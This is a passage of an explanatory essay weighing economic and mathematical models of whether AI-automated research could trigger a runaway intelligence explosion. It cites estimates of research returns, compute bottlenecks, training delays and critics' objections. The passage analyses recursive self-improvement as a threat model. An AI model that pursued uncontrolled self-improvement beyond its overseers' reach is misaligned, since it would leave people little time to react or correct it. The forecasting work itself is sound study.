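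Hall also doubted that an AI would be unusually good at improving its own code. He argued that if programming were so easy to automate, people would already have assistants that drastically improved their work. Programmers lacked such assistants in 2009 but have them now. However, the companies that make these assistants sell them to other programmers, including at rival AI companies, so some of the gains spread through the economy much as Hall expected.

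## Models and estimates of diminishing returns

Hanson's argument about a list of ideas and Hall's about 30,000 copies both depend on whether problems get harder faster than the researchers get better. Neither man measured this, but the economist Charles Jones had already published a model in 1995 that makes it measurable. The model was meant to explain why technology kept improving at a fairly steady rate while the number of researchers multiplied. People who study AI now apply it to software.

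### The model

The version for AI is

A' = A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when a program needs half the compute to do equally well, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team that at first improves its software by 10 per cent a month will manage only 5 per cent a month once the software is four times as efficient.

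R depends on hiring when people do the research. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, doubling A lets that hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives A' = c·A^(1+λ−β). This is the power law y' = c·y^p with p = 1+λ−β, so percentage growth speeds up if λ is larger than β.

The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to software research, is above 1 in exactly those cases. If research effort has been growing steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. For example, if input doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. People can therefore estimate r from the historical record of human research, before AI has taken over any of it.

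Suppose AI now does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each takes 1.11 times as long.

| Improvement | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings (32-fold) | 26 months | 30 months | 37 months |
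| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 67 months | 120 months | 383 months |

In theory, the project with an r of 1.2 reaches infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. But for the first two years it would be hard to distinguish from a project growing at a constant rate, and after a thousandfold improvement, efficiency still takes 3 months to double. Progress speeds up for as long as r stays above 1, but the acceleration can be slow.

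The speed-up also depends on λ even when r stays the same. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is again 1.2, but the first five doublings take 24 months instead of 26. No fixed power law can produce a stall followed by a breakthrough. That would require β to rise and then fall, which might happen if an AI used up one set of ideas and then became able to come up with a much easier set.

### Falling research productivity

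The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They measured research productivity by comparing how fast a technology improved with how much research went into it, so if the number of researchers doubles and the pace of improvement stays the same, productivity has halved. As Thorstad reports, they found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years only because companies put in 18 times as much research. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Bloom and his co-authors found rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

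Thorstad adds an example from medicine. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

The figures for chips can also support an intelligence explosion, though sceptics often cite such figures against one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, which makes r about 5. Ideas for better chips were getting harder to find, so β was above zero, but it was only about a fifth of λ, and a runaway requires only that β be smaller than λ.

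This doesn't mean that chips were close to runaway progress, because people designed them and the number of designers doesn't double with each doubling in chips. New chips also need new factories, however good the designers are. But the figures show that diminishing returns alone can't settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. *From Grind to Grasp* gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples of inventions that can outweigh the rising difficulty, because they let more people build on earlier work.

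### Estimates for software

Measuring r for AI requires data on how fast software improves and how fast research effort grows. Estimates of software progress are fairly consistent for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given level of performance to halve, all between 6 and 8 months. Data on research effort is harder to find. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that detailed records of software research over time are uncommon.

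Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected the available estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gave most weight to Epoch's work on image recognition, which used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's estimates for four other kinds of software were more scattered:

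| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated r for algorithms of every kind. The typical family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives an r of about 4, though they warned that their assumptions were questionable.

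They then adjusted these figures by judgement. Better training methods combine with better prompting, scaffolds and faster running, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might raise it by about as much again. This led to a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the historical gains came while researchers had growing computing power for their experiments, so the guess for a future in which hardware stays fixed is lower, between 0.5 and 2.

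That final range extends well above and below the threshold, and it depends more on the adjustments than on the data. It is a fair summary of what people knew in early 2025 but weak support for any confident forecast.

Even the pessimistic half of the range allows fast progress. Eth and Davidson supposed that software efficiency takes a month to double once AI has automated the research, and set λ to 1. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, yet efficiency rises about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings would take less than three months in total.

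Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill later made new estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). They first measured effort by the number of published papers, and got central values above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, with language models the highest. The ranges were again wide.

Ho and Whitfill then estimated r using the inputs of a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up about two-thirds of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96. They calculated that if compute stopped growing and only the number of researchers rose, the effective value of r would fall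 to a third of this.

For the same technology, one method gives an estimate above 1 and the other gives one below 1, largely because they count different things as research. Counting papers leaves out engineers who never publish, and counting one company's staff and computers leaves out the people elsewhere whose ideas the company used.

A newer paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), calculates how much a better model speeds up the work on its successor, without using r. It adds up two effects of a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency. The direct effect is that further improvements become easier or harder to find, which corresponds to 1−β. The indirect effect is that more efficient software makes a more capable model, which then does more research. When AI does all the work, this second effect corresponds to λ. Progress accelerates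 without outside help if the two effects add up to more than 1, which is again the condition p > 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so acceleration depends on how much the AI contributes.

Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166. A four-point gain like this would make research about 41 per cent more productive at the estimated rate, short of the 75 per cent needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

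On this evidence, the loop is real but not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation back-of-the-envelope. They think the return has been rising lately and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

### Why r is hard to measure

The forecast is highly sensitive to r. One careful study of image recognition is compatible with values from 0.8 to 2.4. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 12 years when r is 0.8 and 18 months when r is 2.4.

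Research effort is difficult to count because ideas move between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network and drew heavily on work in image recognition. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting only language researchers misses that work, while counting all image researchers includes many who contributed nothing to language. They suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research in companies. If so, a full count would show slower growth in effort, and the true r would be higher than their estimate.

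Progress in software is no easier to measure. The data usually give only an average rate over several years, so anyone using them has to assume the rate was constant. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. It's also unclear how much of the progress came from clever algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. A company could expect to gain less from such changes if it stopped adding hardware.

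Extrapolating the model is also a problem, because economists fitted it to research that grows by a few per cent a year, and automation might multiply research by a thousand within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so enough researchers would finish everything immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant people could do this in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. In a July 2026 report published by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could delay a runaway even after automation. In the model, λ would then fall as the workforce grows.

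The model also treats a more efficient AI as equivalent to more AIs. But doubling the number of copies of an AI doesn't make it cleverer, and as Ho and Whitfill remark, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely keep to a subject, would be of little use. Cleverer researchers might be much more useful than extra ones, which would raise r, but cleverness may also be harder to increase than efficiency, which would lower r.

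Ho and Whitfill think that analysts have already learned most of what they can from historical data, and they propose experiments instead. For example, researchers could be given randomly chosen compute budgets to see how many useful innovations each group finds. This would directly test whether software can keep improving without more hardware, but it would be expensive because some innovations matter only at a scale that few companies can afford. The result would matter because, in the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion requires both that research labour can replace compute and that self-improvement outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

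### Ord on the length of each round

Even a perfect measurement of r would leave something out. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that what matters most for the fastest kinds of growth is how long an improvement takes to go round the loop and help produce the next one. He calls this the generation time. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that is p here, so his threshold of r = 1 is the same as p = 1.)

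The usual equation leaves out generation time because it treats improvement as continuous. In that setting, any p above 1 leads to infinite ability by a fixed date. Ord first shows that this result depends partly on assuming a power law. If A' = A·log A, for instance, percentage growth rises forever, but ability is finite at every date. Something like this might happen if each researcher benefited from colleagues in proportion to the logarithm of their number. With continuous growth, such cases occupy only a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date.

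When improvement happens in rounds, Ord proves that ability becomes infinite by a fixed date only if two conditions hold. The durations of all future rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period, and the gains from those rounds must add up to infinity. Larger gains can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly.

If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers running on their own chips, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. An AI that gained just one point per round would have infinitely many points by the end of that time. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but a hundred rounds take just over 5 years and a thousand take about 7.5 years. Only finitely many rounds finish by any given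 date, so ability at that date would be finite even if every round multiplied it by a trillion.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better method for a model's main training phase takes months, and rewriting a scaffold can take seconds. But the fastest self-improvement loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably soon run out of useful changes.

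So the outcome depends on how generation times and gains behave together:

| Generation time | Gain in each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks so fast that all the rounds fit into a finite period | The total has no limit | Infinite ability by a fixed date |
| Settles at a minimum | A rising percentage without limit | Growth that keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite |
| Settles at a minimum | The same percentage | Steady exponential growth |
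| Settles at a minimum | The same amount | Steady growth in a straight line |
| Any | The total has a limit | Growth that levels off |

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several kinds of growth. Growth would start out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it eventually levels off as the AI approaches some limit. That limit could come from the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a shortage of training data, and it could be far below the best possible intelligence.

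Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles the AI's ability, and the rounds shorten from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5 before settling at one month. In the fifth year, the AI becomes about 4,000 times as capable, though economists would call its growth steady because the rate is constant. This path has no bottleneck before the acceleration, so it looks more like Hanson's changes of growth rate than the stall followed by a sudden breakthrough that Yudkowsky expected, but it could leave people almost as little time to react.

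Ord also concludes that estimating r over a few years cannot confirm or exclude runaway growth unless the shape of the returns curve is already known, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the returns. He would count a p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether p is rising and how much shorter the rounds could become, and he suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

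### Human evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky approached the same question from biology in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. No mind had ever used its intelligence extensively to improve itself, so he looked for evidence about how hard intelligence is to increase.

Yudkowsky's main example was the evolution of humans from an ancestor with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. The human brain is three to four times as large and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. He argued that natural selection would not have kept enlarging the brain if each increase had been worth far less than the last. He also observed that natural selection did not become more capable as it took brains from the chimpanzee's level to ours within several million years, and he saw no sign that each step took vastly longer than the one before. He concluded that a process that did become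 more capable along the way should do much better.

This is an argument that the model's β was small over that range. If ideas for better brains had been getting much harder to find, constant effort would have produced shrinking percentage gains.

The inference is reasonable, and there was little better evidence in 2013. But brains changed in organisation as well as size, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each. Natural selection also favours having surviving offspring, so a brain that was better at gossip might have been worth its energy even if it was no better at research. Yudkowsky himself discussed the difficulty that only a species whose evolution had gone well would be around to study it. Above all, the evidence stops at the human level, while his forecast begins just below that level and extends far beyond it.

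### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad makes that last complaint about a similar argument by Chalmers. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing's design ability was only a relatively small amount greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from one unusually favourable moment, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

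Thorstad and Ord agree that a local measurement of returns can't establish runaway self-improvement. But Ord's mathematics also implies that low returns over a few years can't rule it out, which weakens the sceptic's case.

Thorstad doubts the singularity hypothesis, which he takes to say that the intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. Doubling every two years would be too slow to fit the hypothesis, since a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four more reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits constrain growth, and intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

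Thorstad also warns that rapid growth often slows. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the history of world population that reached infinity in 2026. The curve had described the past well, but the population is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more technical. Bostrom assumed that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If a machine's contribution to its own design then grows with its capacity, p is 2, and the machine becomes infinitely capable after 18 months. Thorstad objects that effort actually rose eighteen-fold. He is right, but with β at about 0.2, as the chip figures imply, and λ at 1, p falls only from 2 to 1.8, which is still a runaway.

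Thorstad's argument therefore depends more on his last reason for doubt, that large gains in hardware may bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. If research ability also rose that slowly, a runaway would be much harder to get. With the chip figures, the feedback would be near the threshold for a runaway if 32 times the capacity only doubled the amount of research.

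This objection is serious, but it depends partly on the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings in chess. Eth and Davidson's model also doesn't need a measure of intelligence, because doubling an AI's efficiency doubles the number of copies that can work on the problem. Ord objects that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour, not strictly one of intelligence. It shows that there could be ever more researchers of a given quality, but not what they could achieve.

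In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one reader argued that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even with strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and its output can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had listed diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not a decisive one, and had asked supporters for an argument strong enough to outweigh them. Both points are right. The estimates of r are an attempt to supply that argument, and so far they show that a runaway is possible but not that it's likely.

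Another commenter disputed the point about bottlenecks, arguing that a shortage of one input need not stop overall progress. A developer who runs short of data, for example, can look for algorithms that need less of it or use compute to produce more. This is a good reply where such substitutes exist, but they may not always exist. A third commenter complained that Thorstad doesn't make clear what evidence would change his mind, other than an actual intelligence explosion. Thorstad does ask for reasons to expect that high growth will last through many orders of magnitude, but it's hard to see how anyone could provide them in advance.

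Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because software can only do so much on fixed hardware. But they see no good reason to think that the first AI able to automate research will be close to that limit. After all, humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science.

So the change could be very large even if Thorstad is right that acceleration won't last. Suppose software starts with the λ of 0.6 and β of 0.5 from the earlier example, and after ten doublings ideas become harder to find, so that β rises to 0.75. By then, a doubling takes 3 months. Each later doubling takes longer than the last, but the next ten take only about 50 months in total. The twenty doublings together make software a million times as efficient in under eight years.

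## Limits set by compute, experiments and time

An AI that can rewrite all of its own code is still limited by the chips it runs on, and it still needs time to run experiments and get their results. The forecasts of software doubling repeatedly on fixed hardware assumed that research effort grows with the number of AI researchers. But if an AI takes one second to think of a new training method and a week on a thousand chips to test it, thinking ten times as fast saves only nine-tenths of a second.

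### The part of the work that stays slow

Amdahl's law applies to research projects as well as to computer programs. If AI makes a share s of the work instantaneous, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−s). For example, if AI eliminates 90 days of a 100-day project, the other 10 remain and the project is 10 times as fast. If it eliminates 99 days, the project is 100 times as fast. If AI instead does the 90 days of work ten times faster, that work takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19, a speed-up of about 5.

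The law caps the pace of progress, but the cap rises steeply as s approaches 1. Suppose AI has taken over 90 per cent of the work and takes over one more percentage point each month. The maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 20-fold in five months and reaches 100-fold four months later. Automation at an even pace could therefore still produce a late surge. This gives the whole-system claim a reason it lacked for why the last parts of the work to come under an AI's control could matter more than the earlier ones.

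Progress could be alarmingly fast even if its speed were capped at a low level. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still bring a decade of progress every year.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, each needing a fixed amount of work. In a laboratory, people whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks, and doing one task very well can partly make up for doing less of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes both effects in its model. If AI automates a share s of the tasks, a fixed staff with unlimited AI labour can do at most (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as much research as it could alone, where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for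 σ, automating 90 per cent of the tasks allows at most about 370 times as much research, compared with 10 times under Amdahl's law.

In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, yet progress can keep accelerating because the limit on it rises as the share of tasks left to people shrinks. For this to happen, AI must keep taking over new tasks, or the ones left to people will hold back progress. It must also keep needing less compute to run, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Simulations based on recent trends produced self-sustaining acceleration 49 per cent of the time. But the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training, so that figure doesn't yet account for the main objection.

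### Whether thinking can replace compute

A careful researcher may learn as much from one experiment as a careless one learns from five, but neither can train a model without a computer. Economists describe trade-offs like this with a formula:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. α sets the weight of compute, and ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. People usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

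If α is 0.5 and ρ is −1, then σ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). K and L both start at 1, so Y does too. With compute fixed, ten times the labour raises the pace to 1.8, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. There is a ceiling whenever ρ is negative, which means σ is below 1, but not when σ is 1 or more.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
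|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

The ceiling limits the pace of progress but not how good the software can get. When progress depends only on AI labour, the growth exponent p is 1+λ−β. Once research effort can't rise any further, p falls towards 1−β. If β is above zero, p is then below 1, so software keeps improving but its growth doesn't run away, however high r was.

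Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against an explosion driven by software alone. It used economists' estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity in American manufacturing, which would cap the pace of AI software progress at about 6 times today's. Tom Davidson set out this objection and his reasons for rejecting it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He found that estimates from the wider economy imply caps of between 2 and about 100 times today's pace. But a factory's need for machines may be a poor guide to how much AI researchers need chips.

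### Evidence from laboratories' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted, which allows σ to be estimated from how the mix responds to prices. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and the company then uses 2 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 2.

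Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute and that limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. A second version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so progress depends on how many of these a company can afford. It gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

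The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute, and the other uses the price of an experiment of a fixed size relative to the largest training run. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as each unit became much cheaper relative to wages, which implies that they were using it in place of other things. But the largest training runs were growing even faster than compute was getting cheaper, so the experiments became more expensive. If compute falls to a tenth of its price while the largest run grows a hundredfold, for example, an experiment of the same relative size costs ten times as much. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on something as its price rose, which implies that they found it hard to do without.

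We can't tell from the data which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, a press report that it was one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. The second version therefore treats the number of large experiments a company could run as constant, although that number is one of the inputs being studied. They also had to fill in many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

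The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar under every check, but calculating the price of compute differently lowered the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is just below the threshold of 1, so a ceiling reappears, though with equal weights it would be high, at roughly 300 times the starting pace.

Whitfill and Wu have since co-written the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict with the earlier ratio, because this estimate counts any training that didn't feed directly into a released model as an experiment.

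The same paper proposes an easy test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Answers that doubling either one alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot would point to a low σ. Managers could be wrong about the effects of a change as large as automation.

### Getting more from the same chips

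Davidson's main reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the code becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, doubling both K and L doubles Y for any value of ρ. This removes the ceiling, and the condition for a runaway is again that λ exceeds β.

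More efficient code does not let a laboratory run more experiments if those experiments have to keep up with the largest models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments that each use 1 per cent of that stock. Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that researchers may be able to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments. Davidson adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving.

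That history is good evidence that large experiments aren't essential, though growth in the number of researchers over the same years may have hidden part of the shortage. It also matters a great deal whether a trick that works on a small model works on a large one. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats this as a key point of dispute about a software explosion.

Some evidence suggests that the most valuable algorithmic improvements need scale. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example in which a model's capability is its training compute T multiplied by either T or the quality of its algorithms A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising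 A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more without extra compute. Such a limit is more severe than one on the pace of improvement, because it restricts how capable the AI can become with the chips it has.

Davidson also expects AI researchers to choose better experiments and to stop unpromising ones early. The manufacturing estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better or faster ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median answer was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they do concern the effect of having better researchers rather than more of them.

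A further reply is that a laboratory with a million AI researchers wouldn't organise its work as a laboratory with a thousand people does. When a factory suddenly hires more workers, they at first queue for the same machines, but over the years the firm finds methods that suit its larger workforce. This may be why economists' long-run estimates of σ are higher than their short-run ones. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. This is more speculative, because they may need to run experiments to find out whether a new way of doing research works better.

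The low estimates also have a difficulty, because the formula treats compute and labour the same way. With ρ at −1 and equal weights, unlimited compute could at most double the progress made by a fixed number of researchers. Few people who have watched AI since 2014 would accept that, and those who reject it have little reason to accept the same limit for labour.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. As the table shows, values in that range have little effect at first but an enormous effect later. He put the chance at 10 to 40 per cent that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would increase a hundred-thousandfold within a year on existing hardware. On this view, a fast acceleration can start despite the shortage of compute, but the shortage may end it early.

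AI systems that do research add to the shortage of compute, because a chip running one of them can't run an experiment at the same time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### Waiting for training runs and tests

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human-level ability to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that a company could match the chip industry's eighteen-fold rise in research effort within hours by moving chips from other work to run more AI researchers. These researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the outcomes, so results would increase far more slowly than the number of researchers. Experiments also tend to get larger as research advances.

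Training the next model is the longest wait. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Even if AI made all the research before each training run instantaneous, a new model would still arrive only about every three months.

AI might also find ways to shorten the training. Eth and Davidson considered training time one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, along with fixed compute, but thought workarounds were plausible. A company can shorten its training runs by accepting a smaller gain from each one. If software becomes four times as efficient, it can keep its 90-day run and get the benefit of four times the compute, or finish in 45 days with the benefit of twice the compute. It can also train an existing model further, which takes much less time than starting again, for as long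 as this keeps improving the model.

Training delays slow recursive self-improvement, but they don't make the jumps users see with each release any smaller. If research speeds up tenfold while training still takes three months, those jumps get larger.

Then someone has to test whether the new version is better. The parts of a model affect one another, so a change that helps by itself may do harm in combination with others. Ten changes that each passed a separate test can be combined in 45 pairs, and there are 1,024 ways to include or leave out each of the ten. With enough chips, copies of an AI could run many of these tests side by side, but extra copies couldn't shorten a trial that depends on the outside world, such as a month-long test of whether a model can manage dealings with customers.

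There is also no quick and reliable measure of general intelligence, least of all for systems that surpass their judges. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it might make self-improvement stall or even go backwards. It is closer to a bottleneck in Yudkowsky's sense than a chip shortage is, because a chip shortage slows improvement, while an AI that can't tell good changes from bad ones may not improve at all.

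### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, bases much of his case on this problem. In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models now help to build their successors. But he argues that runaway self-improvement also requires a closed loop, gains that grow from one round to the next, and no loss of efficiency. He expects enough friction to make progress look more linear than exponential.

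Lambert's first source of friction is that AI does best at research with a single target. An agent can work all night to reduce a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. He writes that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He remembers that AutoML, software that automatically searches for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his own job.

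He also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can find work for 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people decide how chips are allocated. He notes that small optimisations cost less than a million dollars a day, but a company is unlikely to let an AI run experiments from start to finish with billions of dollars' worth of compute.

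Whether the point about parallel agents holds depends on the kind of work. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch in which an OpenAI model produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer could check. Mathematics divides into separate problems, and checking proofs by computer requires no manager. Training one general model is much harder to divide, so Lambert may be right about training but still underestimate how much AI research resembles mathematics. People chose the limit on resources that he describes, and a company in a race might choose differently.

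Losses can slow self-improvement without making it linear. Suppose each gain would trigger another 1.5 times its size, but a fifth is lost at each of three steps along the way. The feedback gain k falls from 1.5 to about 0.77, so successive gains shrink toward zero and the total improvement is roughly four times the first gain. If k had started at 2.5, it would be about 1.3 after the losses, and improvement would still accelerate, but more slowly. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't estimate their size, which the forecast depends on.

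### When a bottleneck gives way

Several of these limits are temporary, and progress can jump when a temporary limit is lifted. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that relies on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half of a total of 100 units of compute. When AI makes its algorithm ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55. Another tenfold improvement brings it only to 50.5, so progress has almost stopped. If AI then learns to make the other algorithm ten times as efficient, the total drops to 5.5, about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the first phase a growth spurt. This sequence looks a lot like the stall and breakthrough of 1998, but here progress stalls because AI can't yet improve the second algorithm, not because it fails to understand its architecture.

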